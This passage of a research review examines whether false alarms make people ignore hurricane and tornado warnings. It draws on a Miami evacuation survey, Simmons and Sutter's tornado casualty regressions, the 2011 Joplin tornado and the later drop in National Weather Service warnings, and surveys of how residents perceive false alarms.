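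Most earlier researchers had treated hurricane experience as a single thing. Demuth and colleagues separated six aspects of it: evacuation, property damage, other financial losses, injury or death, emotional distress, and the overall severity of the impacts. They left injury or death out of the later analysis because only five respondents reported one in their household.

The researchers then looked at four ways each experience might affect the decision to leave. It could change how likely and harmful people thought Julia would be, how afraid they felt, how able they felt to evacuate, or how much good they thought evacuating would do. To estimate each of these indirect effects, the researchers multiplied two numbers: the link between the experience and the belief or feeling, and the link between that belief or feeling and the intention to leave. For instance, people who had evacuated before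 scored 1.20 points higher on the belief that evacuating works, and each point on that scale went with 0.22 more points of intention, so the indirect effect was about 0.26 points. The total effect is the sum of the four indirect effects and a direct effect, which covers any influence of the experience that doesn't go through these four beliefs and feelings.

| Past experience | Respondents who had it | Total effect on intention (points) | Indirect effects that stood out |
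|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating | 46% | +1.59 | All four positive, adding up to +0.64 |
| Property damage | 56% | −0.01 | −0.19 through less belief that evacuating works |
| Other financial loss | 27% | −0.25 | +0.11 through fear |
| Emotional distress | 44% | 0.00 | +0.10 through fear, −0.10 through feeling less able to leave |
| Overall severity, per point on a 7-point scale | Everyone rated it | +0.08 | +0.04 through fear |

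Past evacuation was the only experience with a statistically significant total effect. The two negative indirect effects are weaker evidence because they were significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

Demuth and colleagues didn't ask whether the earlier storm had struck, so the effect of past evacuation can't show what an unnecessary evacuation does. At most, it suggests that false alarms don't discourage people from leaving again, since many hurricane evacuations turn out to be unnecessary. As in the surveys of real storms, some respondents may also just be cautious people who leave for every hurricane. But evacuating once also teaches people where to go and what to pack, and respondents with that experience did feel more able to leave.

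In Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, obvious signs of damage kept people cautious. But in Miami, people whose own property had been damaged were no more willing to evacuate than anyone else, and they were less confident that evacuating would help. Demuth and colleagues suggest that these people may think they can protect their property better by staying, or may worry more about their property than about their lives.

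The comparison group may also hide a near-miss effect. Respondents who reported no property damage include newcomers who have never been through a hurricane and long-time residents who have come through several unharmed. The experiments suggest that these long-time residents should be less willing to leave than the newcomers. A survey testing for a near-miss effect would have to separate the two groups.

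People who had been distressed by a past hurricane were more afraid of Julia, which made them more willing to leave, but they also felt less able to leave, which made them less willing. These effects cancelled out, so distress made no overall difference. Knowing about both effects could still help emergency managers, who could give frightened people detailed instructions on when to leave and where to find help.

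The evidence on fear is mixed. According to Demuth and colleagues, the experiment in *Dynamic Simulation of Hurricane Risk Response* found that past hurricane experience made people less afraid of an imaginary storm and so less inclined to leave. In Miami, every aspect of experience in the table except property damage made people more afraid. "Experience" in the experiment might mostly mean having come through hurricanes safely, whereas the Miami questions were mainly about things that had gone wrong.

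### Imaginary storms and real ones

Nearly all of these results are about what people say they would do. Telling a researcher that you would leave for Julia is easier than leaving, so the average of 7 out of 10 in Miami probably overstates how many of those people would go. The sample is also unusual because the survey company wrote to 17,050 addresses and received 260 completed questionnaires, a response rate of about 1.5%.

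If both groups in an experiment overstate their willingness to evacuate by about the same amount, the difference between people who read about a near miss and people who didn't is still informative. So the experiments are fairly good evidence that harmless near misses make people less cautious, at least when they have little else to pay attention to.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in a real hurricane. Participants have only a few facts to go on, including the near miss, while residents also see their neighbours packing and hear an official order to leave, either of which could easily outweigh the memory of an earlier escape. The effect could also be larger in a real hurricane, because sitting through one at home is probably more persuasive than reading a sentence about it.

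Huang found a very small average effect for real hurricanes. This is compatible with the experiments if some people who had evacuated unnecessarily felt reassured by their escape and others felt they had been lucky. To test this, officials could send some households the usual evacuation message before a real storm, send others the same message with an account of how close the last hurricane came, and record who left.

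## Tornado deaths in places with more false alarms, 1986–2004

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested the cry-wolf claim by counting casualties. If false alarms make people less likely to take shelter, tornadoes should kill and injure more people in places with many recent false alarms. Their 2009 paper, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found this pattern in US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. The paper is the strongest statistical case for the cry-wolf effect.

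### Comparing one tornado with another

Yearly death tolls are a poor guide to whether warnings work. The National Weather Service installed Doppler radars between 1992 and 1997. In *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2011) compared individual tornadoes, adjusting for their strength and location, and found that expected deaths were about 30% lower once the local forecast office had its new radar. Yet tornadoes killed 248 people in the six years before installation began and 424 in the six years after it ended. A few violent tornadoes in populated places can easily produce a difference of that size.

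Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, report a version of the false-alarm regression in full. It covers 20,605 tornado paths, each within a single state, so a tornado that crosses from Alabama into Georgia counts twice. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 1,988 injured someone.

Deaths are whole numbers and usually zero, so an ordinary straight-line regression fits them badly. Sutter and Simmons used a Poisson model, which gives the probability of 0, 1, 2 or more deaths from a tornado with an expected toll of λ. The expected toll depends on the tornado's characteristics, x₁, x₂ and so on:

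ln λ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, each characteristic multiplies the expected number of deaths. If a term on the right goes up by 0.1, expected deaths rise by about 10%, whether the tornado would otherwise have killed one person or fifty. In a Poisson model, the variance of the counts equals their mean. Injury counts vary more than that, so the economists used a negative binomial model for those, which allows the extra variation.

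The model includes the length of the tornado's path, the time of day, the month, and whether it was a weekend. It also includes the tornado's rating on the Fujita scale, which runs from F0 to F5 according to damage. An F5 has about 27,000 times the expected deaths of an otherwise identical F0. For the counties in the path, the model includes population density, mobile homes, income, poverty, education, age and commuting time. A separate term for each year accounts for nationwide changes such as the spread of the internet. Because the model also includes the warning's lead time, if there was a warning, it compares tornadoes that came with similar warnings but struck places with different records of false alarms.

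### Which false alarms to count

It isn't obvious which false alarms should matter for a given tornado. The national FAR can't be used to compare places, because it is the same everywhere at any one time. Sutter and Simmons calculated the FAR from all the warnings in the state during the 12 months before each tornado. They dropped tornadoes in states with no warnings in that period.

They also tried measuring false alarms by forecast office area and by television market, over one year and over two. Television markets are perhaps the most sensible choice, because people who watch the same station hear about the same warnings, while someone in Houston may not know about a false alarm in Amarillo. Simmons reports in a slide presentation, *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, that each of six definitions of the FAR gave statistically significant increases in deaths and injuries.

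So the result probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice of boundary. But the six measures overlap heavily, and a region that is dangerous for some other reason could have a high FAR on all of them.

### The size of the effect

In the 2009 article, a rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio (FAR) was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The 2010 chapter has lower estimates of 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries for a rise of one standard deviation, or 0.117.

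For example, suppose a tornado has an expected toll of 10 deaths in a state with a FAR of 0.70. The chapter's coefficient on the FAR is 0.784 for deaths. In a state with a FAR of 0.817, the same tornado with the same warning would have an expected toll of:

10 × exp(0.784 × 0.117) ≈ 11.0

On the chapter's estimate, the worse record of false alarms adds one death. On the 2009 article's estimates, the toll would be between 11.2 and 12.9. Nobody could detect this difference in a single tornado, because chance could easily make the toll 7 or 14. Tornadoes killed about 59 Americans a year between 1996 and 2006, so a rise of one standard deviation in false alarms everywhere would mean about 6 more deaths a year on the chapter's estimate, or 7 to 17 on the article's.

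These estimates are imprecise. The chapter's standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1% to 19% for the increase in deaths and 2% to 15% for the increase in injuries. Those intervals may be too narrow, because tornadoes that strike the same state in the same month have almost the same FAR, so they aren't independent tests of its effect.

Simmons and Sutter also credited the national fall in the FAR over the period with 4–11% fewer deaths and 4–13% fewer injuries. The fall was small. Doppler radar lowered the FAR from 79% to 76%, and by 2004 it was 74.4%. The chapter's coefficient implies that a drop from 79% to 74.4% would reduce expected deaths by about 3.5%, slightly less than the article's low estimate of 4%.

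### How much sheltering would have to change

The economists had no data on whether anyone took shelter. But if the cry-wolf effect explains the extra deaths, their estimates imply how much less people responded to warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2011) report in *Tornado Warnings*, a chapter of their book, that a warning 6 to 10 minutes ahead roughly halves expected deaths compared with no warning, and that forecasters warned of 69% of tornadoes in 2004. Suppose that 100 tornadoes would each kill one person if nobody were warned, and that forecasters give a well-timed warning for 69 of them. The warnings prevent 34.5 deaths, leaving 65.5. Deaths would rise by 10%, to about 72, if the warnings lost about a fifth of their effect and prevented only 28. For deaths to rise by 29%, the warnings would have to lose more than half of their effect.

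A fifth of the people who would have responded to a warning could plausibly stop doing so when the false-alarm ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82, although that would be a big change in behaviour. A loss of more than half is hard to believe, particularly since *Cry Wolf Effect?* found that counties' recorded false-alarm ratios did not predict whether residents took protective action. Forecasters also warned of fewer tornadoes earlier in the period, so people had fewer warnings to ignore, and the response to each would have had to weaken even more to produce the same rise in deaths. The higher 2009 estimates therefore probably include something besides the cry-wolf effect.

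### More detection or fewer false alarms

Lowering the threshold for issuing a warning catches more tornadoes but also produces more false alarms. If false alarms weaken the response to every warning, the additional ones could lead to as many deaths as the additional detection prevents. Simmons and Sutter found that lead times and false alarms had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by raising or lowering the threshold.

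In the example of 100 invented tornadoes, raising the POD from 0.69 to 0.79 lowers expected deaths from 65.5 to 60.5. With the chapter's coefficient, a similar rise in the FAR, about 10 percentage points, would cancel that gain. With the highest 2009 estimate, a rise of less than 4 points would cancel it, assuming a standard deviation of the same size.

The policy conclusion therefore depends on how many more false alarms forecasters must issue to catch another tornado. In Holiday and colleagues' 2018 data, a lower threshold would have caught many more tornadoes with only a slightly higher FAR. Based on the chapter's figures, that would save lives. Simmons and Sutter were more cautious in a passage from their book reposted on TraderPlanet, writing that they had "not precisely quantified" the trade-off.

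In 2017 Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). Forecasters had been doing so since the deadly 2011 season, and had missed more tornadoes as a result. The 2009 conclusion doesn't support that policy, because it implies that accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or the reverse, would save no lives.

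False alarms also waste time. Sutter and Simmons valued the time Americans spent under tornado warnings at about $3 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of their estimate of what tornadoes cost the country. That figure includes everyone in a warned county, even people who carried on as usual.

### Other reasons a place might be deadly

Places with more false alarms could have more tornado deaths because they are dangerous in other ways. The 2010 regression has no term for state or region, so it compares Alabama with Kansas as well as with itself in other years, and the two states differ in many ways besides their false alarms.

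In their book, Simmons and Sutter name four major vulnerabilities: mobile homes, tornadoes at night, tornadoes in autumn or winter, and the southeastern United States. The regression includes the first three but not the Southeast. If southeastern states also tend to have a high FAR, the estimated effect of false alarms will include some deaths there that had other causes.

| Difference between places | Why deaths could be higher | Why the FAR could be higher | What the 2010 regression includes |
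|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Weak buildings | Mobile homes are common in rural areas, where people miss some tornadoes | County share of mobile homes |
| Night-time storms | People are asleep | Observers can't see the tornado | Time of day, in five blocks |
| Storm type | Some storms give people less time to react | Some storms make tornadoes harder to predict | Damage rating and path length only |
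| Forecasting difficulty | Warnings are late or missing | Forecasters have poorer radar data | Lead time, but not radar coverage |

Housing affects tornado deaths more than false alarms do. About 43% of tornado deaths between 1985 and 2007 occurred in mobile homes, which made up 7.6% of US housing in 2000. A rise of one standard deviation in a county's share of mobile homes increases expected deaths by 36%. But the county share is a crude measure of how many mobile homes a tornado hit, because the average tornado damages 0.3 square miles and a typical county covers about 1,000. The regression also doesn't account for how well the homes were built or whether they have basements.

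A tornado between midnight and 6 a.m. also has nearly 2.5 times the expected deaths of one in the early afternoon. The regression adjusts for the hour and the month separately, so it adjusts for 7 p.m. in the same way in June, when it is light, as in December, when it is dark. An effect of 10% is small compared with these differences, so even a slightly incomplete adjustment could produce much of it.

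The type of storm can strongly affect how often warnings are false. *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019) describes an experiment in which 30 forecasters issued warnings for recorded storms. Their scores were perfect for a supercell, a long-lived rotating thunderstorm, but every warning they issued for a squall line, a long band of thunderstorms, was false. The experiment used only a few storms, but a region with many squall lines could well have a high FAR. It wouldn't necessarily have more deaths per tornado, because supercells cause nearly all tornado deaths. Ignoring the type of storm could therefore understate a cry-wolf effect instead of creating a false one.

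Radar coverage is a more likely source of error in the other direction. Cho and Kurdzo found that forecasters issue more false alarms where the radar picture is coarser and miss more tornadoes where radars cover less of the air above. The lead-time variables account for tornadoes with late warnings or none, but not for timely warnings that were vague about where the tornado was heading.

Gaps in the records could also create a link between false alarms and deaths. If nobody sees a weak tornado, its warning counts as a false alarm and the tornado is left out of the casualty data, but tornadoes that kill someone are always included. So a state that often misses harmless tornadoes will have a higher FAR and more deaths per *recorded* tornado, even if everyone there obeys every warning. Adjusting for damage ratings and rural population should remove much of this bias, but probably not all of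 it.

In the same regression, warnings issued 16 to 20 minutes before a tornado were associated with 57% more deaths than no warning. The economists Sutter and Simmons think this is probably an anomaly caused by a handful of deadly tornadoes that had long warnings. In 1987, for example, a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, even though the warning came 22 minutes ahead. Many residents watched Spanish-language television networks that didn't broadcast the warning.

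Only 41 tornadoes caused half of the deaths in the data, so a few unusual cases could also distort the estimate for false alarms. The injury estimate deserves more weight because many more tornadoes injured people than killed them, and injuries were lower with a warning at every lead time.

### The link in later data

Cho and Kurdzo, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, ran a regression on tornadoes from 1998 to 2017 to estimate the value of weather radars. They combined deaths and injuries, and adjusted for the number of people in the tornado's path, its energy, the share of people in mobile homes, and whether there was a warning. A rise of 0.117 in the FAR again went with more casualties, about 7% more than otherwise expected (a coefficient of 0.579). This is close to the 9% that Sutter and Simmons found for injuries, which make up most casualties.

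They also analysed October 2007 to December 2017 alone and got almost the same coefficient, 0.622. None of those tornadoes were in the earlier data. Forecasters had also stopped warning whole counties and instead drew each warning around the storm, which cut the average warned area from 2,370 to 967 square kilometres. The link between false alarms and casualties is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence of one period or a result of the old county warnings.

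But Cho and Kurdzo are less able than Simmons and Sutter to say what causes the link. They didn't account for season or time of day, and they used each place's average FAR over many years rather than its FAR in the 12 months before a tornado, so their study is even more a comparison of places that may differ in other ways. They attribute the link to people having learned to ignore warnings but, like Simmons and Sutter, didn't measure how anyone responded.

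A better test would compare the effect of the FAR on deaths from warned and unwarned tornadoes. People can only ignore a warning if they receive one, so under the cry-wolf claim a high FAR should increase deaths from warned tornadoes and make little difference to the rest. If it increased both equally, something other than lost trust in warnings would have to be the cause. Neither the 2010 chapter nor Cho and Kurdzo's regression allows the effect of the FAR to differ between warned and unwarned tornadoes. Researchers could also add a term for each state to test whether, for example, tornadoes in Alabama kill more people after a year with many false alarms than after a year with few.

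## The Joplin tornado of 2011 and the cut in false alarms that followed

On 22 May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, a city of about 50,000 in southwestern Missouri. Forecasters had warned the whole city 17 minutes before the tornado touched down, but most of the residents investigators later interviewed hadn't taken shelter at the first alert. Many said they heard sirens all the time. From 2012, forecasters across the country issued fewer tornado warnings, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes.

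### The warnings on 22 May

The main sources for the day are two federal investigations. The National Weather Service published *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011) four months after the tornado. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that investigates building failures, published *Technical Investigation of the May 22, 2011, Tornado in Joplin, Missouri* (Kuligowski, Lombardo and colleagues, 2014). Most of the times below come from the Weather Service's timeline.

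| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:30 | Tornado watch for southwestern Missouri |
| 5:09 | Tornado warning for a storm to the north, covering only the northeast of Joplin |
| 5:11 | Sirens sound for three minutes |
| 5:17 | Tornado warning for the storm that later struck, covering all of Joplin |
| 5:34 | Tornado touches down southwest of the city |
| 5:36 | Tornado enters western Joplin |
| 5:38 | Sirens sound again for three minutes as the worst damage begins |
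| 5:50 | Tornado is leaving the city |

Joplin's emergency manager sounded the first siren mainly because of reports of funnel clouds across the border in Kansas. The most important warning came at 5:17, but he was reluctant to sound the sirens again so soon and waited 21 minutes, until someone reported a tornado on the ground.

The tornado was up to a mile wide, and the National Weather Service rated it EF5, the highest rating on the Enhanced Fujita scale. Kuligowski and colleagues give the death toll as 161, and other counts range from 159 to 162. It was the deadliest US tornado since modern records began in 1950.

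### Waiting for a second sign of danger

The National Weather Service team visited Joplin in early June and based its account of the public response on interviews with 54 residents. Most first learned of the danger from a siren, which didn't indicate what was coming or how bad it would be. The majority then looked for more information, and took shelter only after between two and nine signs of danger, such as a siren, a darkening sky, a television report or a call from a relative.

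One man heard the first siren and turned on his television, which showed a warning for an area seven miles to the north. He went out onto the porch with his family and smoked a cigar. At the second siren he went back inside, but the television still led him to think the threat was to the north. The tornado destroyed the house as the family reached the top of the basement stairs.

Three things persuaded most people to take shelter. Some saw the tornado, though rain hid it until it was very close. Others saw it live on television or heard presenters telling them to take cover. Many responded to the second siren because Joplin normally sounded its sirens only once for each alert.

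An "overwhelming number" of those interviewed had grown used to the sirens. One resident said, "all sirens mean is there is a little more water in the gutter." People also believed that tornadoes missed Joplin, and some spoke of a protective bubble around the city. Kuligowski and colleagues found that only one tornado rated EF2 or higher had hit Joplin between 1950 and 2011, while 182 had struck within 80 miles. Decades of seeing tornadoes miss the city could have made residents feel safe even if every warning had been accurate.

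The man on the porch doesn't fit the cry-wolf claim very well. He took the siren seriously enough to check it, but the correct information he found was about a different storm. The NIST investigators blamed slow responses partly on such conflicting information, and partly on people not knowing about the tornado, believing Joplin was immune, or distrusting the local alarm system.

### False warnings and routine sirens

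Residents who complained about false alarms mostly meant the sirens, which the National Weather Service didn't control. Under local policy, the emergency manager sounded them when someone reported a tornado heading for Joplin or when thunderstorm winds were likely to exceed 75 miles an hour. If the sirens sounded and a violent windstorm came without a tornado, the manager had followed the policy, but anyone who took the sirens for a tornado alarm would call it false.

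Joplin had many false tornado warnings, but the investigators found no evidence that its sirens had a high rate of false alarms. Of the 18 warnings that covered the city from 2005 through 2011, 14 were false (78%), which was close to the national average. The local figure for 2007 to 2011 was 92%, but it comes from only a dozen or so warnings. Apart from a one-minute weekly test, the sirens had sounded at most about once a year since 2007. Residents believed that both the warnings and the sirens had often been false alarms.

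People seem unlikely to tire of a siren that sounds once a year. They may also have been counting the weekly tests, which outnumbered the real soundings by about 50 to 1, or tornado warnings on television. Even if the National Weather Service had eliminated its own false alarms, the sirens would still have sounded for strong winds and weekly tests.

### How many people responded in time

Another survey suggests that people responded better to the warnings. In *Tornado Warnings and Tornado Fatalities*, Paul and Stimers surveyed 107 people who had been in Joplin that evening. Of these, 96 had received a warning before the tornado struck, and 86 of them said they had at least five minutes' notice. Of the 96 who were warned, 76 took shelter and 20 didn't do so immediately.

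Nine of the 20 said they hadn't believed the warning, and five of those nine said this was because warnings were very common in the area. So only about 5% of the people who received a warning gave frequent warnings as their reason for not sheltering at once. Of the other 11, five hadn't realised the danger was imminent, two had no time, two misunderstood the instructions and two were in their cars. In a later regression on the survey, the researchers linked compliance to how many sources people had heard the warning from, whether they were at home, whether they had been through a tornado before, and their gender.

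The two sets of interviews can be reconciled. If someone ignored the first siren and ran to the bathroom at the second, the National Weather Service team would count that person as having delayed, but the same person could have told Paul and Stimers that they had taken shelter after a warning. The local emergency director also told Paul and Stimers that people paid little attention to the first siren, but many sheltered after the second.

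The sample also probably overrepresented people who had fared better in the tornado. The interviewers found people in places such as shopping centres and restaurants, and about half of them reported no damage to their property. Only eight had lived in the worst-hit zone, because many survivors from that area had moved away.

### From slow responses to deaths

The Natural Hazards Center's *Too much too soon warning fatigue lent to Joplin tornado death toll* is an example of how people read the federal assessment at the time. The assessment team had been more careful, saying it was unclear how many of the dead had failed to take shelter and whether sheltering sooner would have saved them.

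Many people in Joplin had nowhere safe to go. About 82% of homes had no basement, and Kuligowski and colleagues attributed 135 of the 161 deaths to building failures. They found no evidence that anyone who died had been underground. Some people died outdoors, in vehicles or on their way to a safer part of a building, so some probably died because they delayed. Paul and Stimers blamed the high death toll on the tornado's strength, its path through a crowded area and the weakness of the houses.

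The interviews can't show how many more people would have sheltered at once with fewer false alarms, because everyone in Joplin had lived with the same sirens and there was no other group to compare them with. Suppose that 30 of every 100 residents sheltered at the first siren and the other 70 blamed false alarms for their delay. Halving the number of false alarms might have raised that 30 to 32, or to 60.

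Survivors' explanations are also unreliable evidence of whether false alarms made people ignore the warning. Survivors gave them after learning how destructive the tornado had been, when "the sirens are always going off" may have been easier to say than "I wanted to finish dinner". People often check a warning before acting on it, and some in Joplin would have done so even if the sirens had never been wrong. The interviewers also couldn't speak to the people who died, who may have responded differently.

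### Fewer warnings from 2012

The assessment team recommended a system with different levels of warning, rather than simply fewer warnings, to keep the existing probability of detection (POD) while making people less inclined to see warnings as false. It added that reducing false alarms was not guaranteed to change people's responses much. Davies (2011), in *An additional look at the Joplin tornado, after the assessment report*, welcomed the attention to false alarms and to levels of warning, which he had also suggested.

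But forecasters did start to warn less, and the probability of detection (POD) fell. Brooks and Correia (2018) analysed every US tornado warning from 1986 to 2016 in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. They separately counted the tornadoes that forecasters warned of before touchdown, only after touchdown, or never.

| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned during the tornado | Never warned |
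|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 70.1% | 8.5% | 21.4% |
| 2012 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| 2013 | 52.8% | 11.9% | 35.3% |
| 2014 | 46.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| 2015 | 52.5% | 12.6% | 34.9% |
| 2016 | 50.2% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

If a tornado counts as detected only when the warning came before touchdown, the probability of detection averaged 66% from 2008 to 2011 and 53% from 2012 to 2016. The false alarm ratio fell by roughly half as much, from about 75% to about 70%.

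Lead times also became shorter. When forecasters warned before touchdown, they gave an average of 18.8 minutes' notice from 1986 to 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016. If tornadoes without advance warning count as zero minutes, the average fell from about 12 minutes to about 8. This was partly because forecasters began to issue most warnings for about 30 minutes instead of 45. A tornado that forms 40 minutes after a warning begins falls inside a 45-minute warning but outside a 30-minute one, so shorter warnings remove the longest lead times from the average and make some tornadoes count as missed.

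Brooks and Correia attribute the change mainly to a higher threshold for warnings, which they think was a response to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially Joplin's. They infer this from the pattern of warnings, and the evidence is fairly strong. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes was much the same as before, and severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not attracted the same concern about false alarms, hardly changed in 2012.

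Later figures suggest that the stricter threshold has lasted. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019), in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, used regional data up to 2017 and again found that both scores fell from 2012. The service also kept missing its POD target through fiscal 2022, and it issued close to its usual number of warnings in 2025. The 2025 count gives no sign of a return to more liberal warning, although it also depends on how stormy the year was.

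### Why the two scores fell together

Forecasters never have perfect evidence that a storm will produce a tornado. Storms that produce one tend to look more dangerous on radar, but some look harmless, and many storms that look dangerous never produce one. If forecasters require stronger evidence before they warn, they issue fewer false alarms but also fail to warn of more tornadoes.

Brooks and Correia use a standard model from signal detection theory, the mathematics of making yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. It gives each storm a score for the strength of the evidence for a tornado. The scores of storms with and without tornadoes form two overlapping bell curves, and forecasters warn when a score is above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, represents the forecasters' skill. Moving the threshold changes the number of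 warnings but not the skill.

The example below applies this model to 1,000 invented storms, 100 of which produce a tornado. The curves are 1.2 standard deviations apart. Brooks and Correia consider values in this range realistic.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 260 | 170 |
| Correct warnings | 66 | 53 |
| False alarms | 194 | 117 |
| Missed tornadoes | 34 | 47 |
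| POD | 66% | 53% |
| FAR | 75% | 69% |

The higher threshold removes 90 warnings, 77 of them false and 13 correct. Forecasters miss 13 more tornadoes, so the POD falls. The FAR falls too, because about 86% of the dropped warnings were false, compared with 75% of all the original warnings. These changes closely match the real ones after 2011, which suggests that forecasters became more reluctant to warn without becoming better or worse at recognising tornadoes.

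When the FAR drops six points, from 75% to 69%, the number of false alarms in the example falls by 40%. Joplin would have had about 8 false warnings over the same period instead of 14. Residents could well notice that, even if they wouldn't notice the change in the FAR.

### Fewer needless alarms or more missed tornadoes

Supporters of the change can point out that, in the example, it prevents about six false alarms for each additional tornado missed. The warnings are also shorter, so anyone who shelters for a whole warning does so for 30 minutes instead of 45.

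Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak. POD fell most for tornadoes rated EF0 and EF1, which seldom kill anyone, but lead times fell by about the same amount for tornadoes of every strength. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, point out that the official targets for POD, FAR and lead time are the same regardless of a tornado's strength. Missing a brief tornado in a field therefore lowers the POD as much as missing a violent one in a city.

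The increase in missed tornadoes is still a considerable drawback. The share of tornadoes with no warning rose from an average of 25% in 2008–2011 to 35% in 2012–2016, or roughly 130 more tornadoes a year out of about 1,400. A weak tornado can kill people in mobile homes, and residents who get no warning may lose trust in forecasters just as they might after a false alarm.

It isn't clear whether the change saved lives overall. In Sutter and Simmons's casualty regression, a one-point drop in FAR was associated with about the same reduction in casualties as a one-point rise in POD. Forecasters reduced the FAR by about 6 points, but the POD fell by about 13. If the additional missed tornadoes were as deadly as the average one, the change probably increased casualties. Since most were weak, missing them did less harm, and the change could have saved lives if people responded much better to the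 remaining warnings. The case for the lower FAR depends largely on that better response, but the National Weather Service has no data on how the public responds, so it can't tell whether it happened.

### Stronger wording for the worst storms

Impact-based warnings are meant to give people a more convincing signal without raising the threshold for every warning. The National Weather Service first tried them in Kansas and Missouri in 2012 and later adopted them nationally. Most tornado warnings have no damage label. Forecasters add "considerable" when they have good evidence of a more dangerous tornado, and reserve "catastrophic", which makes the warning a tornado emergency, for violent tornadoes that threaten populated areas.

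Several of the Joplin residents interviewed had asked for something similar. One wanted a regular warning and a "panic button" warning. If forecasters rarely use the strongest wording, it could have the same effect as the unusual second siren, and a false ordinary warning needn't make it less credible. But people could learn to ignore ordinary warnings and wait for the stronger ones, even though an ordinary warning may be the only one they get.

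Forecasters also need to know how bad a tornado is before they can use stronger wording. Tornado emergencies already existed in 2011, but the National Weather Service team found that forecasters issued none for Joplin because they didn't recognise the tornado's size in time. The tornado had strengthened within minutes, and the radar scanned the lowest part of the storm only about once every five minutes. By 5:40 the radar showed a large ball of debris over the city, yet the forecasters' messages at 5:42 and 5:48 were worded much like earlier ones. A tornado emergency at 5:40 would have been too late for western Joplin, but it could have given people on the eastern side a few minutes to find shelter.

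## Surveys of whether people notice false alarms and stop sheltering

Researchers can survey people in many places about what they did when warned, then compare the answers with each county's recorded false-alarm ratio (FAR). Unlike casualty statistics, these surveys record whether people say they took shelter, and unlike interviews in one city, they can compare people who have had many false alarms with people who have had few. Three large American surveys took roughly this approach, and their results conflict on whether false alarms affect how people respond to warnings.

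For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They picked counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and finished calling within a month of each event, so people described what they had recently done. Many surveys instead ask what people would do in an imaginary storm.

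Because the survey was done so quickly, the interviewers rang each number at most four times, when 10 to 12 attempts are more usual, and the response rate was only 11%. They called only landlines. About 31% of the respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of residents in those counties, and two-thirds were women.

### What people mean by a false alarm

The interviewers asked people to describe a false alarm in their own words, and three coders sorted the answers.

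| Definition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A justified warning that didn't come true | 41.1% |
| An unjustified warning | 35.2% |
| Don't know, or an unclear answer | 8.5% |
| A siren test or a malfunction | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no reason given | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing as a false alarm | 2.3% |

A typical answer in the first group was "a funnel cloud that never touched down". People in the second group blamed someone, such as a spotter who had mistaken something else for a tornado. One said of forecasters, "they lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about".

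About three-quarters of respondents defined a false alarm partly by the reason for the mistake, which the official count ignores. This supports the argument by Barnes and colleagues that people don't judge warnings by a simple yes or no. It also means two neighbours with the same history of warnings can report different numbers of false alarms. For example, someone who counts siren tests could report one false alarm a week even if the county's forecasters had never made a mistake. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, an earlier study found that some southern residents also counted tornado watches that passed without a tornado.

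People who defined false alarms as unjustified warnings tended to say that false alarms were more frequent, although the correlation was weak (0.15). The regression in the same article seems to show the opposite, with a coefficient of −0.843, which Trainor and colleagues found hard to interpret. The way they coded the answers may explain the difference. The regression lists coefficients for men, white people and households without children, all of which they coded as 0. If it also lists the coefficient for the 0 answer on definitions, the −0.843 describes people who did *not* call false alarms unjustified, and the two results agree.

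### Few people say that false alarms are common

Trainor's respondents rated how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), and 64.8% answered 1 or 2. But most of these areas had a recorded FAR above 50%.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* reports a similar gap from an online survey of 4,049 people in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, people put the frequency of false alarms at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the recorded FAR in their counties averaged 87%. In Jauernic and Van Den Broeke's (2017) online survey of 640 undergraduates in Nebraska, the average estimate was 45%.

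The telephone survey and the southeastern one both asked how *frequent* false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false, so the answers don't show that people believe most tornado warnings come true. The average southeastern respondent lived in a county with about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years. If 87% of those were false, the county had about two false alarms a year. A resident could correctly call that infrequent and still know that most warnings had been false.

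When asked a separate question about accuracy, the southeastern respondents rated tornado alerts at about 64 or 65 out of 100. This is somewhat better evidence that people consider the alerts more accurate than the official scores indicate. Respondents may have counted an alert as accurate if it correctly described the storm's path or its wind and hail, even if no tornado formed.

The two ratings were also almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.03. If people had understood them as opposites, those who reported more false alarms should have rated accuracy lower, making the correlations negative. At least one of the questions therefore didn't measure what it was meant to, more likely the one about frequency.

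Residents' ratings barely follow their county's official FAR. The correlation was 0.075 in the telephone survey and about 0.01 in the southeastern one. This isn't surprising, because warnings are so rare. In a county with 12 warnings in five years, a FAR of 83% means that 10 were false and a FAR of 92% means that 11 were. The difference is one tornado somewhere in the county, perhaps 30 kilometres from the resident and four years before the survey.

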